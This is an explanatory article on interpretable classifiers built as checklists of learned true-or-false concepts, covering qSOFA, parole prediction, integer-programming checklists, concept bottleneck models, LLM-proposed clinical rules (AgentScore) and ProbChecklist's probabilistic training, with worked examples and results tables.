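# Explaining Classifiers with a Checklist of Learned True-or-False Concepts

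## What a checklist of learned concepts is

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, to one of a set of categories. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute a prediction through very many numerical operations that people can't interpret as reasons. Some classifiers instead estimate whether a few properties hold for the input, then compute the prediction from those properties alone. If each property is either true or false, and only the number of true ones matters, the classifier is a checklist. Doctors have long used checklists whose items medical experts chose and defined. In a checklist of learned concepts, a training procedure finds the items in the data, and people have to work out what each one means.

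### The parts and the rule

A concept is a property of an input, such as "has a curved upper stroke" for a handwritten digit. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a function that gives every possible input a number from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), with values in between for degrees. Each item on the checklist is a binary concept, which takes only the values 0 and 1. The item is ticked when the concept's value for the given input is 1.

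The model's concept extractor turns the raw input into concept values, and its prediction head turns those values into the final prediction. The head receives only the concept values, so input information missing from them cannot affect the prediction.

A checklist is one particular kind of head. Makhija, De Brouwer and Krishnan (2024), in *Learning Predictive Checklists with Probabilistic Logic Programming*, define it for M binary concepts c1, c2, ..., cM and a threshold T:

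predict "yes" if c1 + c2 + ... + cM is at least T, and "no" otherwise.

T is the only adjustable number in the head. The rule requires at least one true concept when T = 1 and all of them when T = M. Obtaining good concepts is the difficult part. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, but a small adjustment usually leaves a true-or-false value unchanged, so there is no sign of whether it helped. Makhija and colleagues therefore train with soft concepts, which can take any value between 0 and 1, and convert them to true or false when the checklist is used.

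### An example by hand

qSOFA is a hospital checklist that flags a patient who meets at least two of its three criteria. It identifies patients with a suspected infection who are at greater risk of a poor outcome, and an international task force introduced it in 2016, according to *The Central Role of the Inflammatory Response in Understanding the Heterogeneity of Sepsis-3*. *Diagnostic and prognostic value of interleukin-6, pentraxin 3, and procalcitonin levels* lists the criteria: systolic blood pressure of 100 mmHg or less, at least 22 breaths a minute, and a score below 15 on the Glasgow coma scale, which measures alertness.

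A patient with a blood pressure of 95, 24 breaths a minute and a full coma score of 15 gets ticks of 1, 1 and 0. These add up to 2, which reaches the threshold, so the prediction is "yes". The calculation uses nothing else about the patient, so the list of ticks is the explanation. The patient has low blood pressure and fast breathing, and two signs are enough.

The ticks also show what would reverse the prediction. If the blood pressure had been 110, or the breathing normal, the count would have been 1 and the answer "no". Adding the third tick would not change the answer, since 3 also reaches the threshold. A single change can reverse the prediction only when the count is exactly T (remove any tick) or exactly T − 1 (add any missing one). For a patient with all three signs, reversing the prediction would require removing two ticks.

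Suppose a hospital had no such list, only raw monitor recordings and a note of which patients got worse. A network with three outputs, trained on this data, might produce 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2 for this patient. Ticking each output above 0.5 gives the same ticks and the same prediction. But training didn't require the first output to stand for low blood pressure, so someone would have to study the patients who receive that tick to find out whether it does.

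A rule can be easy to read and still perform poorly. In qSOFA, a blood pressure of 100 gets the same tick as a pressure of 60, while 101 gets none. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's 2026 *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommends several other tools over qSOFA for screening hospital patients with a single test. NEJM Clinician's *Updated Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* attributes this to qSOFA's lower sensitivity, meaning that it misses more of the people who have sepsis. One of the preferred tools, SIRS, is also a checklist, dating from 1992, with four signs and a threshold of two.

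### Where equal weights come from

In 1928, the sociologist Ernest Burgess used a points system to estimate which prisoners would violate parole. He compared the records of 3,000 men from three Illinois prisons on 21 items, such as type of offence and number of associates (Schuessler, 1955, *Parole Prediction*). A man got one point for each item on which men like him had violated parole less often than average. Counting every item equally drew objections from the start. In the original table, which covers 1,000 men, 1.5% of those with 16 or more points violated parole, compared with 76% of those with two to four points. Illinois began using such predictions in 1933 (Burgess, 1936, *Protecting the Public by Parole and by Parole Prediction*). The tables gave a risk for each range of scores, while a checklist adds a threshold to give a yes-or-no answer.

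In 1930 the criminologists Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck objected to giving every item equal points, because some items separate violators from the rest much better than others. A year later George Vold compared weighted and unweighted scores on Minnesota cases and found that they ranked the men in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. Schuessler judged that later research had weakened Vold's conclusion without overturning it. Another study found that 12 items predicted as well as Burgess's 21.

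None of this made parole prediction accurate. Across 22 published tables, error fell by an average of only 16% compared with making the same prediction for everyone. Schuessler blamed abrupt social changes and the lack of items that sharply separated the two groups, not the method of adding up the items. If the same is true of other problems, finding better items matters more than improving their weights.

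In medicine, the appeal of checklists was practical. In *Learning Optimal Predictive Checklists* (2021), Zhang, Morris and colleagues point out that clinicians can easily scrutinize a checklist before adopting it, and can then use it from a printed sheet without much training. They can also stop as soon as they have T ticks. Most medical checklists came from panels of experts, or from statisticians who rounded off more complicated formulas. Zhang and colleagues instead used integer programming, a method for optimizing over whole-number choices, to search for the most accurate checklist.

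Computer scientists found the same rule by analyzing neural networks. *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1991) extracts rules of the form "if N of these M conditions are true" from trained networks. (Zhang and colleagues swap the letters and write "M of N".) In Towell and Shavlik's example, a unit Z has seven inputs and switches on when the weights of its active inputs add up to more than 10.9. Averaging similar weights gives inputs A, C and F a weight of 6.1 each and the other four a weight of 1.1 each. One strong input and all four weak ones total 10.5, which is too low, while any two strong inputs total 12.2. The weak inputs therefore never affect whether the unit switches on, and it reduces to "if 2 of A, C and F, then Z", a checklist with M = 3 and T = 2.

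On two DNA analysis problems, the extracted rules classified new examples at least as well as the networks had. But the method suited only networks that Towell and Shavlik had built from experts' rules, and many of the extracted rules still used weights rather than plain counts.

### Three choices that people run together

Anyone who builds a classifier on concepts has to settle three things:

- where the concepts come from: people can define them and label examples, or training on the final task can determine them;
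- what values they take: true or false, or something graded;
- what the head does with them: count the ticks, or give each concept its own weight.

These questions can be answered independently. For example, a model can weight concepts it has learned, or count concepts that people defined.

The best-known design in this family is the concept bottleneck model, which first predicts concepts and then predicts its output from those concepts alone. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived this older idea for modern neural networks, using concepts supplied by people. They trained one model to recognize 200 species of bird in photographs, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Another predicted the severity of arthritis in knee x-rays, using 10 signs that radiologists had scored on graded scales.

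The bird model shows why it helps to treat the choices separately. Its labels were binary, but in two of the three training schemes the head received unbounded scores rather than ticks. When Koh and colleagues instead fed the head probabilities between 0 and 1 in one of those schemes, the error rate rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, so the graded detail in the scores helped the predictions. That detail may also have carried information that the concepts' names do not cover, a problem known as leakage. The head was a weighted sum for the birds and a small neural network for the x-rays. So the original concept bottleneck model differs from a checklist of learned concepts on all three counts.

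| Classifier | Source of the concepts | Values | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| qSOFA | medical experts | true or false | count, T = 2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | items selected from clinical records | true or false | count |
| Koh and colleagues, birds | human labels | graded | weighted sum |
| Koh and colleagues, x-rays | human labels | graded | small neural network |
| Makhija and colleagues | training on the final task | soft in training, true or false in use | count |

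Koh and colleagues found that predicting through concepts reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. The best bird model was wrong on 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network, and the best x-ray models were slightly more accurate than the standard one. A user could also correct a concept and see the prediction change. Replacing two of the predicted x-ray concepts with their true values cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

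### Why learn the concepts

These results depend on concept labels for the training examples. Labeling 112 attributes in each of the 11,788 bird photographs takes about 1.3 million answers, and the answers in the dataset were so noisy that Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. The x-ray labels have to come from radiologists. This effort can be worthwhile when examples are scarcer than expert time, since one of the x-ray models matched the standard network with a quarter of the training data. But Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) note in *What's in the Bottle?*, their survey of the field, that in many problems nobody knows the full list of relevant concepts beforehand.

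Knab and colleagues describe two ways of obtaining concepts. The first starts with names and trains the model to detect what they refer to. This used to require human labels, but many recent systems get both the names and the detection from models pretrained on images and text. A checklist of learned concepts uses the second way, which starts with patterns in the data and names them later. This requires no concept labels, but Makhija and colleagues acknowledge that the meaning of a learned concept can be unclear, and that the model's interpretability then depends partly on the concepts themselves.

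Checklists of learned concepts are a small part of a field that has grown quickly. Of the works that Knab and colleagues surveyed, 2 date from 2020, 2 from 2021, 6 from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% deal only with images. Graded values and linear heads are the most common choices, and only 11 of the more than 100 methods in the survey's classification use discrete values alone.

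### Explanations inside the model and explanations added later

A post-hoc explanation is computed after a model has been trained. LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM are well-known methods that score parts of an input by their influence on the output, and Towell and Shavlik's rule extraction was an early post-hoc method. These methods leave the model unchanged, so the explanation is separate from the model and may not match it. A checklist, by contrast, makes its prediction by counting ticks, so the ticks are part of the calculation and removing one lowers the count.

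Koh and colleagues tested a post-hoc alternative to their design. They took standard networks that had learned without concept labels and trained simple detectors, called probes, to find the concepts in the networks' internal activity. On the birds, the probes got about 9% of concept values wrong, against 3% for the concept bottleneck models. They also point out that even an accurate probe does not give a way to change one concept inside the network without changing the rest, so it is hard to test whether the concept affects the prediction.

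However, the built-in explanation covers only the last step, from ticks to prediction. It doesn't explain how the extractor turned the input into ticks, and in most of these systems the extractor is a neural network as opaque as the ones the checklist was meant to replace.

### What makes an explanation good

Faithfulness is how well an explanation reflects what the model used to reach its prediction. A checklist's ticks are faithful to its count because the count is computed from them. Describing a tick as "the patient's blood pressure was low" is faithful only if the tick responds to low blood pressure, which requires evidence when the concept is learned.

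A checklist is brief if a person has only a few concepts to read. Knab and colleagues treat brevity as essential, because people find it hard to follow a prediction that rests on many concepts at once. Methods that discover concepts without labels often return hundreds or thousands of them.

The concepts should also suffice to predict the output, which the literature calls completeness. Kůr and colleagues measure it by how closely the best possible head could reproduce a trained model's output from the concepts alone. A checklist passes that test automatically because its output is computed from the concepts, so what matters is whether they suffice to predict the right answer. Two patients with identical ticks always get the same prediction, so if only one has the disease, the checklist is wrong about one of them. Three binary concepts distinguish at most eight kinds of patient, and counting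 the ticks merges those into four totals. A checklist can therefore fail even when its concepts contain enough information for a more flexible head. Adding concepts helps with completeness but makes the checklist longer.

Finally, people have to understand the explanation, but researchers do not always ask them whether they do. Towell and Shavlik assessed their rules by reading them, and judged one set "somewhat murky" but far easier to follow than the 3,000-link network behind it. That is an easy standard to meet, and a stricter test would be whether biologists given the rules could predict how the network would classify a new strand of DNA.

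## Checklists built from clinical records

Medical records are the easiest data to learn a checklist from, because people have already largely defined the concepts. Each patient is a row in a table, and each column holds something that clinicians decided to record, such as age, heart rate or the answer to a question. A checklist item applies a cut-off to a column, for example "heart rate of at least 100", so its meaning is clear from the start. A computer still has to choose the columns, the cut-offs and the number of ticks required for a positive prediction. These choices depend on one another, since a sign that predicts little alone may be useful in combination with others.

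### Choosing items with an integer program

An integer program consists of unknown whole numbers, inequalities that they have to satisfy, and a total to minimize. Zhang and colleagues put the search for a checklist into this form. Suppose for now that every column contains only zeros and ones. The unknowns are:

- a selection variable for each column, equal to 1 if the column is on the checklist and 0 if it isn't;
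- the threshold T;
- a mistake indicator z for each patient, equal to 1 if the checklist is wrong about that patient.

The selection variables add up to M, the number of items. Multiplying each selection variable by a patient's entry in that column and adding up the results gives the patient's number of ticks, k.

With nothing else in the program, a solver could set every z to 0 and return a "perfect" checklist. Two inequalities prevent this by linking z to the ticks:

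- for a patient who had the outcome: B × z ≥ T − k
- for a patient who did not: B × z ≥ k − T + 1

B is a fixed number large enough that both inequalities always hold when z is 1. B = 8 is enough for checklists of up to eight items. If T = 3 and a patient with one tick died, the right-hand side of the first inequality is 2. Setting z to 0 would require 0 ≥ 2, so the solver has to set z to 1 and count a mistake. If the patient had three ticks, the right-hand side would be 0 and z could stay at 0. For a patient who survived, the right-hand side of the second inequality is 1 with three ticks, which forces a mistake, and 0 with two.

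The total to minimize is

missed cases + W × false alarms + a × M + b × T.

W is the weight of a false alarm relative to a missed case, and is 1 unless the user changes it. The last two terms only break ties between equally accurate checklists, first in favor of the shortest and then in favor of the lowest T, which lets a clinician stop counting soonest. To ensure this, Zhang and colleagues set a below 1 divided by the number of patients times the number of columns, and b smaller still. In their heart disease data, with 330 rows and 82 columns, the total penalty for eight items is less than 0.0003 of a mistake.

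This program minimizes the number of mistakes directly, whereas most training methods minimize a smooth substitute for it. Users can also add requirements as inequalities. A hospital, for example, can limit the number of items or the share of missed cases, or require any checklist that includes an item on coughing to include one on fever.

### Choosing cut-offs at the same time

Most clinical measurements are not binary. The simplest solution is to split each one at its median before training, but the median has no particular connection to the disease. Zhang and colleagues instead gave the program several candidate columns for each measurement, one per cut-off, and constrained it to select at most one. In their experiments, the four cut-offs for each continuous measurement divided the patients into five equal groups.

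Choosing cut-offs during training instead of using medians greatly reduced the error on some tasks. For recognizing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from five questions about symptoms, answered on a scale from "never" to "very often", the test error fell from 17.1% to 0.5%. The resulting checklist predicted ADHD if at least two of the five symptoms occurred at least "sometimes". For heart disease, the error fell from 28.8% to 16.7%. Overall, the error fell on five of the seven tasks and rose slightly on the other two. Zhang and colleagues warn that offering the program every possible cut-off could lead to overfitting, in which the checklist fits chance patterns in the training data.

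Extra cut-offs also make the search much larger. With 20 questions and four cut-offs for each, there are about 8.3 billion ways to choose eight items. Each selection can have a threshold from 1 to 8, giving about 66 billion possible checklists.

### What the optimality gap tells a user

Solvers avoid checking every checklist by ruling out large groups of them together. A solver might separate the checklists that include a certain item from those that don't, then calculate a lower limit on the number of mistakes checklists in each group can make. If that limit is no lower than the number of mistakes made by the best checklist found so far, the solver can discard the whole group. To speed this up, Zhang and colleagues started the solver from a checklist found by a quick approximate method, and solved problems with few items before moving on to longer lists.

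When the solver runs out of time, it returns its best checklist along with a lower bound, a value that no allowed checklist can beat. The optimality gap is

1 − (lower bound ÷ value of the best checklist found).

The heart disease checklist had a training error of 13.6% and a gap of 54.5%, so no allowed checklist could have a training error below 6.2%. That bound may be far too low, and it is unknown whether any checklist gets close to it.

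A gap of zero proves that no allowed checklist makes fewer mistakes on the training data, so a user who needs better accuracy must give the program other columns or cut-offs, relax the constraints, or use another kind of model. A checklist from an expert panel has no such proof, so nobody can tell whether its errors come from a hard problem or a poor choice of items.

Zhang and colleagues rarely closed the gap. They gave the solver up to an hour, and with cut-offs chosen during training, only the ADHD checklist reached a gap of zero. The gaps on the other six tasks ranged from 54.5% to 83.2%. With median cut-offs, which leave fewer possibilities to search, the solver also reached zero on heart disease and post-traumatic stress. On those two tasks, the checklists proven optimal had higher test errors than the unproven ones, which had better cut-offs and a larger choice of items.

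### Results on seven clinical tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on seven prediction tasks, with at most eight items per checklist. They used five-fold cross-validation, dividing the data into five parts and testing on each part after training on the other four. They duplicated examples of the rarer outcome until both outcomes were equally common, so always giving the same answer would produce an error of 50%.

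The main comparison was with equal-weight scoring, the older shortcut, which fits a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and then replaces each weight with a single point. The table also includes two models with no limit on length, logistic regression itself and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. All figures except the number of patients are percentages. The checklists in the table use cut-offs chosen from several candidates.

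| Task | Patients | Equal-weight test error | Integer program test error | Logistic regression test error | XGBoost test error | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 594 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Death after cardiogenic shock | 8,815 | 23.0 | 22.6 | 21.6 | 26.3 | 83.2 |
| Death with kidney failure | 1,722 | 37.9 | 33.8 | 30.9 | 25.3 | 82.4 |
| Death in hospital | 21,139 | 33.8 | 29.2 | 25.0 | 28.0 | 80.4 |
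| Post-traumatic stress | 873 | 10.2 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 9,766 | 34.2 | 33.9 | 33.0 | 36.6 | 73.4 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 16.1 | 16.7 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 54.5 |

Zhang and colleagues count five wins out of seven for the integer program over equal-weight scoring. The table appears to show six, but the count of five uses each method's better set of cut-offs, and equal-weight scoring did better on kidney failure with median cut-offs (33.2% error). Several of the differences are small. The clearest win is on death in hospital, where the integer program's error stayed between 29.0% and 29.5% across the five tests, while the error of equal-weight scoring never fell below 32.3%.

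How much error a checklist adds also depends on the task. For readmission, the checklist's error was 0.9 percentage points higher than that of logistic regression. This checklist flags a patient with at least three of six signs, including an admission in the past year, a stay of at least eight days, and chronic or uncontrolled pain. For death in hospital, the difference was 4.2 points. For kidney failure, XGBoost was 8.5 points better than the checklist.

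Because of the duplicated examples, these error rates do not apply directly to a hospital ward. In the original records for the hospital mortality task, 13.2% of patients died. If the checklist were right about 70.8% of the patients who died and the same share of those who survived, it would flag about 347 of every 1,000 patients, of whom only about 93 would die.

### Error against number of items

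Zhang and colleagues also plotted the error in predicting death in hospital as they raised the limit from one item to eight. A single item, which checked whether the mean coma score between 36 and 48 hours into the stay was at most 14.17 out of 15, had a test error of 37.8%. With up to eight items, the error was 29.2%. The integer program typically beat equal-weight scoring throughout this range.

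Longer lists helped because T could rise along with M. When Zhang and colleagues fixed T at 1 and allowed up to eight items, the solver still returned only the coma score. With T = 1, adding an item can only change predictions from "no" to "yes", which catches more deaths but also raises more false alarms. The more accurate checklist required two ticks, so one sign alone was not enough to predict death. Fixing T at 1 also raised the test error from 8.7% to 16.2% for post-traumatic stress and from 16.7% to 29.1% for heart disease.

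### A shorter questionnaire for post-traumatic stress

The PCL-5 is a questionnaire that screens people for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). It has 20 questions, each with five possible answers from "not at all" to "extremely", and can take more than ten minutes to complete. The questions cover four groups of symptoms: unwanted memories and dreams, avoidance, changes in mood and thinking, and changes in arousal such as irritability. A provisional diagnosis requires answers of "moderately" or higher to at least one question in each of the first two groups and at least two in each of the others. A specialist then assesses the person.

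Zhang and colleagues looked for a checklist that would give the same provisional diagnoses with at most eight questions. Their data came from 873 people who had visited an emergency department after a traumatic event. Missing a case seemed worse than a false alarm, so they limited missed cases to 5% in the training data and minimized false alarms. The resulting checklist predicts PTSD if at least four of these eight items are true:

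- avoiding thoughts about the experience, at least moderately;
- avoiding activities or situations, at least moderately;
- blame for the experience, at least a little;
- feeling distant or cut off, at least quite a bit;
- irritable or angry outbursts, at least moderately;
- loss of interest in activities, at least moderately;
- repeated disturbing dreams, at least moderately;
- trouble experiencing positive feelings, at least moderately.

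On the people held out for testing, the checklist agreed with the full questionnaire 90.9% of the time. It missed 6.3% of the provisional diagnoses and raised false alarms for 10.8% of the people without one, or 4 missed cases and 12 false alarms in a test group of about 175 people.

Some disagreement arises because a plain count cannot require symptoms from every group. A person who ticks blame, distance, loss of interest and trouble with positive feelings reaches the threshold of four. But all four belong to the mood group, and the full questionnaire gives no diagnosis if the person avoids nothing. The 90.9% measures agreement with a screening questionnaire, and a specialist might disagree with both the checklist and the questionnaire.

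The program minimized false alarms, so the optimality gap of 70.8% applies to them. The checklist's false-alarm rate in training was 6.6%, so the solver had shown only that no permitted checklist could get below about 1.9%. A noticeably better eight-question version may exist.

The share of missed cases was 4.7% in training but 6.3% in testing, above the 5% limit, because constraints in an integer program apply only to the patients in the training data. Zhang and colleagues had a larger problem of this kind when they tried to make a kidney failure checklist equally reliable for six groups defined by sex and race. They limited the difference in false-alarm rates between any two groups to 15 percentage points. The largest difference was 13.9 points in training but 38.3 on new patients. This was still better than the 54.5 points without the constraint, and some of the test groups seem to have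 been very small. Even so, a hospital would have to check whether such a limit holds for its own patients.

### Letting the program set the thresholds

A list of four candidate cut-offs may not include the useful one. In *Learning predictive checklists from continuous medical data*, Makhija, de Brouwer and Krishnan (2022) instead made each cut-off an unknown that can take any value. The ticks then become unknowns too, because they change when a cut-off moves. Further inequalities set a patient's tick to 1 if the measurement is above the cut-off and to 0 otherwise. This adds one unknown for each measurement of each patient, or 22,000 in each of their experiments, which used 2,200 patients and ten measurements.

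The task was to predict sepsis in intensive care patients from hourly values of 34 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. Makhija and colleagues reduced each variable's values to their mean, standard deviation and last value, then kept the ten most informative of these numbers. About 37% of the patients in their samples developed sepsis.

The learned checklists had eight items on average and an accuracy of 63.69%, barely better than the 62.77% from always answering "no". A neural network reached only 64.96%, which suggests that the ten numbers did not contain much information about sepsis. Recall, the share of sepsis cases that a model catches, improved more. It was 0.40 with learned thresholds, compared with 0.12 when Makhija and colleagues used the earlier integer program and cut every measurement at its mean.

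This higher recall came with more false alarms. Among 1,000 such patients, of whom 370 have sepsis, the checklist with learned thresholds would catch about 148 cases and raise about 132 false alarms, while the one with mean cut-offs would catch about 44 and raise about 44. Because the new checklist flags far more patients, its higher recall alone does not prove that its cut-offs separate patients better. Most of the learned cut-offs ended up close to the means. The only two far from them were for the variation in inspired oxygen and in troponin, a protein that signals heart damage. In a fairer comparison, Makhija and colleagues set a logistic regression to the same recall of 0.40. Of the patients it flagged, 54.5% had sepsis, compared with 56.3% for the checklist, a difference well within the variation between samples.

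### Letting language models propose the rules

Both integer programs select from quantities already in the table. Clinicians also reason with quantities derived from several measurements, such as heart rate divided by blood pressure, or the rise in a blood value since yesterday. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) estimates that 50 variables allow about 7.6 trillion rules of this kind. Testing them all, at a tenth of a second each, would take about 24,000 years. The paper's system, AgentScore, uses a large language model to suggest rules that make medical sense, then tests them on patient data.

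The model has to write its rules in a fixed format. They can use cut-offs, ranges, categories, ratios, differences, counts, changes over time, and short combinations with "and" or "or". It sees the names of the variables, summary statistics and test results, but no individual patient's record. AgentScore then builds a checklist as follows:

1. In each of up to 100 rounds, the language model proposes one to three rules.
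2. Ordinary software tests how well each rule separates the two groups of patients by itself, and discards weak ones.
3. The software also discards a rule if the positive patients who tick it are almost exactly those who tick a rule it has already kept.
4. Another call to the language model rejects rules that make no clinical sense. It cannot change a rule or add one.
5. The language model assembles a checklist of at most six of the remaining rules and revises it in response to test results. The software keeps the version that does best on validation data, which are patients set aside for this purpose, and calculates T.

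These tests use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A single rule needs at least 0.60 to pass the second step. A rule that is true of 50% of the patients with the outcome and 30% of the others just passes. The threshold is deliberately low because weak rules can be useful in combination.

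One checklist predicts which intensive care patients will need drugs to raise their blood pressure. It predicts that a patient will need them if at least two of four items are true: mechanical ventilation, a heart rate at least 1.5 times the mean blood pressure, a high level of urea nitrogen in the blood, and a white blood cell count in the top quarter. The earlier programs could use a ratio like the one in the second item only if someone had already added it to the table.

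AgentScore's rules can also count one measurement twice, even though each item is worth one point. A checklist for predicting death in cystic fibrosis has one item for lung function of at most 50% of the expected value and another for at most 30%. A patient at 25% gets both points, which is enough to reach the threshold of two, so severe loss of lung function counts double. The programs of Zhang and colleagues prevented this by allowing only one item per measurement.

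### How the agents compare with earlier methods

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues compared AgentScore with other methods on eight hospital prediction tasks. They also ran two of those methods on AgentScore's surviving rules, to separate the value of the rules from the value of the procedure that selects them. One of the two was FasterRisk, which fits scores with small whole-number weights. They limited these weights to −1, 0 and 1.

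| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Language model without tests on data | 0.59 |
| Integer program of Zhang and colleagues | 0.62 |
| The same program with AgentScore's rules | 0.65 |
| FasterRisk | 0.68 |
| FasterRisk with AgentScore's rules | 0.69 |
| AgentScore | 0.71 |
| Logistic regression | 0.72 |
| Decision tree | 0.73 |

The language model working without tests had the weakest result in the table. Its medical knowledge helped it suggest rules, but most of the accuracy came from checking those rules against patient records. The full system came close to logistic regression and decision trees, which don't have to produce a simple count.

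The integer program had a lower average than AgentScore but did better on three of the eight tasks, all of them about which patients with lung disease would stay in hospital for a long time. Results close to chance on other tasks lowered its average. Even with AgentScore's rules, its AUROC for predicting the need for blood pressure drugs was 0.50, compared with 0.76 for AgentScore. Only 10.7% of the patients in that task needed the drugs, so a checklist that predicts "no" for every patient makes few mistakes, though its AUROC is only 0.50. A program that minimizes mistakes may produce a checklist close to this unless users rebalance the data, as Zhang and colleagues did, or give missed cases more weight.

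Tests on patients from other institutions also gave mixed results. The integer program predicted deaths in intensive care slightly better than AgentScore when both were trained on one hospital's patients and tested on another's, with an AUROC of 0.76 against 0.74. Neither did well on cystic fibrosis when trained on patients in the United Kingdom and tested on patients in Canada. AgentScore had an AUROC of 0.60, and the integer program had 0.45, which is worse than guessing.

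Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues also varied the maximum number of rules. AUROC rose steadily on all the tasks as the maximum increased, but on many of them four or five rules performed well and more added little. They set the limit at six because a clinician has to remember the list. The established clinical scores they surveyed are about as short, with a median of five items, but this doesn't show how many items people can actually use.

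Eighteen clinicians compared four AgentScore checklists with scores from FasterRisk and were told to assume that both were equally accurate. Twelve preferred the AgentScore style overall, one preferred FasterRisk and five had no preference. They did not see checklists from the integer program, so their answers are stronger evidence for simple counts than for rules from a language model.

### Why these methods need a table

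All of these methods need each column to be meaningful on its own. "Heart rate of at least 100" is a useful item because a heart rate means the same thing for every patient. In a photograph, each column is the brightness of one pixel, and a cut-off on one pixel is very little help in identifying what the photograph shows. If a handwritten digit moves slightly to the left, its curved upper stroke covers different pixels, although a person would still tick "has a curved upper stroke". To detect the stroke, a model has to combine many pixels in a way that still works when the digit moves.

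The same problem arises with signals and text. Makhija and colleagues reduced hourly measurements to means, standard deviations and last values before using them, so a brief dangerous spell could look the same as a series of harmless fluctuations. Zhang and colleagues' readmission task drew on doctors' notes, but separate language software had already turned them into columns. AgentScore can construct new quantities only by combining named variables in ways its format allows. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss a predictive pattern that the language model would not describe.

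Neural networks can find patterns in raw data, but they are hard to combine with an integer program because it searches through separate combinations of whole numbers and doesn't show which small adjustments to the network would help. In 2022, Makhija and colleagues planned to build their solver into a neural network as one of its layers. In 2024, Makhija and colleagues replaced the integer program with a checklist based on probabilities, which let their system, ProbChecklist, learn its concepts from raw data.

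## How ProbChecklist learns concepts and checklist together

ProbChecklist treats each soft concept as the probability that the concept is true. It uses these probabilities to compute the probability that the checklist predicts "yes", so neural networks can learn the concepts from only the final yes-or-no labels.

### From raw data to concept probabilities

Makhija and colleagues divide each input into sources, such as the hourly readings of one vital sign, one image in a series, or a clinical note. Each source has its own concept extractor, which outputs one or more soft concepts. With ten vital signs and two concepts for each, the checklist has M = 20 items.

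Any network with outputs between 0 and 1 can serve as an extractor. For images, Makhija and colleagues used convolutional networks, which detect local patterns. For text they used BERT, a pretrained language model, and for some of the hourly measurements they used LSTMs, which process a sequence one step at a time. Because the extractors are separate, a concept learned from heart rate can't depend on temperature, which narrows down what the concept might mean.

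The simplest extractor takes a single number, multiplies it by a weight, and adds a constant. It then converts this score s into a probability with the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−s). Suppose training gives a weight of 0.1 and a constant of −10 for heart rate. A rate of 90 then has a score of −1 and a probability of 0.27, while rates of 100 and 110 have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.73. The checklist item is ticked when the probability is above 0.5, so it amounts to "heart rate above 100". So on a table of measurements, ProbChecklist learns cut-offs, much as the 2022 integer program did.

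### Applying a rule to uncertain facts

Probabilistic logic programming applies a definite rule to facts that are only probably true. *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) combined it with deep learning by using neural networks to supply the probabilities.

One of their examples is a game with two coins and an urn of red and blue balls. The player wins if at least one coin lands heads or the ball is red. A network has to learn to recognize heads, but the training examples show only whether the player won. Suppose the network currently gives the coins probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 of being heads, and the ball is red half the time. Each combination of true and false facts is a "possible world", and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its parts. The program adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which the player wins. The player loses only if both coins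 land tails and the ball is blue, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04, so the probability of winning is 0.96.

This game is a checklist with M = 3 and T = 1. ProbChecklist uses the same method with the rule "at least T of the M concepts are true". In the game, people decided beforehand that the first fact means "the first coin is heads", but ProbChecklist's concepts start with no meaning. The rule does not give them one, because swapping two concepts leaves the count unchanged.

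### The probability of at least T ticks

Take three concepts with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and a threshold of T = 2. Each concept can be true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The probability of a combination is the product of p for each true concept and 1 − p for each false one. Four combinations have at least two ticks:

| Ticks | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
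| 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.108 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 | 0.432 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.072 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.012 |

They add up to 0.624, which is the probability of a "yes". The other four combinations make up the remaining 0.376.

Training minimizes a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. ProbChecklist's loss for one example is

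−log(probability of the right answer).

If this patient had the outcome, the loss is −log(0.624) = 0.47. If not, it is −log(0.376) = 0.98.

### What each extractor learns from an example

To see how one concept affects the result, separate it from the others. If the first concept is true, the others need to supply only T − 1 ticks, and if it is false, they need to supply T. So

P(yes) = p1 × P(at least T − 1 others) + (1 − p1) × P(at least T others).

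When p1 rises by a small amount, P(yes) rises by that amount multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities on the right. "At least T − 1" and "at least T" differ in only one case, so the multiplier, or gradient, is

P(exactly T − 1 of the others are true).

This is the probability that the concept decides the answer, because the other ticks fall exactly one short. For the first concept, it is the probability that exactly one of the other two is true, which is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. Raising p1 from 0.90 to 0.95 would raise P(yes) by 0.05 × 0.56 = 0.028, to 0.652. The gradients for the second and third concepts are 0.74 and 0.42. The same formula gives 0.4 and 0.05 for the two coins, matching the values Manhaeve and colleagues report.

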